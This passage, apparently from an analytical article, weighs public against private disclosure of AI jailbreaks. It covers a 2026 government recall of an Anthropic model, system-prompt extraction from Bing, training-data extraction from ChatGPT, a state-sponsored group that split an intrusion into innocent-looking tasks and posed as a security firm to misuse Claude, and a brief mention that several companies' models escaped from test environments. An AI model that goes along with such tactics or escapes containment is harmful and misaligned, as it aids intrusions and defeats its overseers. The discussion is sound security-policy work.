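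The recall may change how other companies treat jailbreak reports. One person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI developers from being open with the government. A company that expects a recall has reason to fix jailbreaks quickly, but also to avoid receiving written reports of them. Anthropic, however, responded by opening another channel for reports.

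### Public and private reports compared

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that once a flaw in ordinary software became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. That supports Schneier's view that publicity gets flaws fixed.

There seems to be no comparable study of jailbreaks, only individual cases. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, posted the system prompt of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. His method soon stopped working, possibly because the publicity led to a quick fix, but he got the prompt again with a different method.

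Later that year, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that a simple request could make ChatGPT recite passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published 90 days later, in November. Within days of publication, users noticed that ChatGPT answered the request with a warning that such requests might violate OpenAI's terms. OpenAI may have been responding to the report, the deadline or the many people who tried it after reading about it.

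Private reporting has had equally mixed results. Several vendors changed their services after CERT/CC told them about the "Inception" jailbreak, but Rokach and Fire found most companies' responses inadequate.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because they are an unrepresentative sample of disclosures. A researcher who reports a jailbreak under a non-disclosure agreement and gets a quick fix usually can't talk about it, while one whom the company ignores has a reason to complain publicly. Private reporting therefore probably works better than the known cases suggest. The known public jailbreaks are also a skewed sample, because people remember the ones that embarrassed a company and forget the posts that nobody at the company read.

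Even when a fix follows a publication, the publication may not have caused it. Developers test their own models and replace them often, so a jailbreak can stop working because of an unrelated change. Fable 5 is unusual because Anthropic said publicly which report its new classifier was meant to address.

### How quickly attackers follow

Attackers can begin using a published software flaw within hours. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, found signs that someone had exploited the Log4Shell flaw about nine days before it became public, but saw mass exploitation only after disclosure. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraș examined flaws that attackers had been using in secret and found that attacks increased after disclosure, in some cases as much as 100,000-fold. Secrecy had kept these flaws from all but skilled attackers, who are far outnumbered by those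 who rely on other people's work.

Published jailbreaks also remain available for a long time. A study of prompts collected during 2023 found a highly effective one that had been online for more than 240 days.

There is some direct evidence that malicious users try published jailbreaks. In January 2025 Google's threat intelligence team described a handful of cases in which unskilled people had copied old public jailbreak prompts into Gemini and added requests for things like malicious code. Gemini's safeguards largely stopped these attempts. Google was reporting on its own product and could count only the attempts it had noticed, but this is about as close as anyone has come to tracing misuse to publication.

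More capable attackers may not need a published prompt. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The group had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. By then, hobbyists had been posting jailbreaks based on false identities for almost three years. The attackers might have learned from them, but pretending to be someone else is an obvious trick that they could easily have thought of themselves.

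The evidence doesn't show how many attacks published jailbreaks have made possible, or how many they have prevented by getting flaws fixed. Only developers could find out much more. They could search their records for the exact wording of a published prompt, count how often it appears before and after publication, and check what those users asked for next. The count would miss anyone who reworded the prompt or ran a model on their own computer, but even a rough figure would be better than either side's guesses.

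### The November pause

Anthropic has since held back models without a government order. On November 30, 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" the company believes more capable models require.

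In June, Anthropic kept a model on sale because it considered a reported bypass minor. In November, it held back models because it judged its own filters too weak. The decisions are consistent if the newer models can do more harm, since the same filter would leave more at risk. Delaying a release also disrupts customers less than withdrawing a model they already depend on.

Amodei did not attribute the pause to any particular jailbreak, and the company says it found the weakness itself. Outside reports may have helped set the standard, as may the June recall or the incidents over the summer in which several companies' models escaped from test environments.

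Amodei also wants legislation that could require developers to hold back unsafe models. Anthropic had said, even while objecting to the June order, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it used a transparent legal process based on technical facts. That process would have required officials to explain what was wrong with Fable 5 and Anthropic to respond with its evidence. Instead, the company received a letter in June that gave no specific details of the security concern, and the public got two incompatible accounts of a report it could not see.
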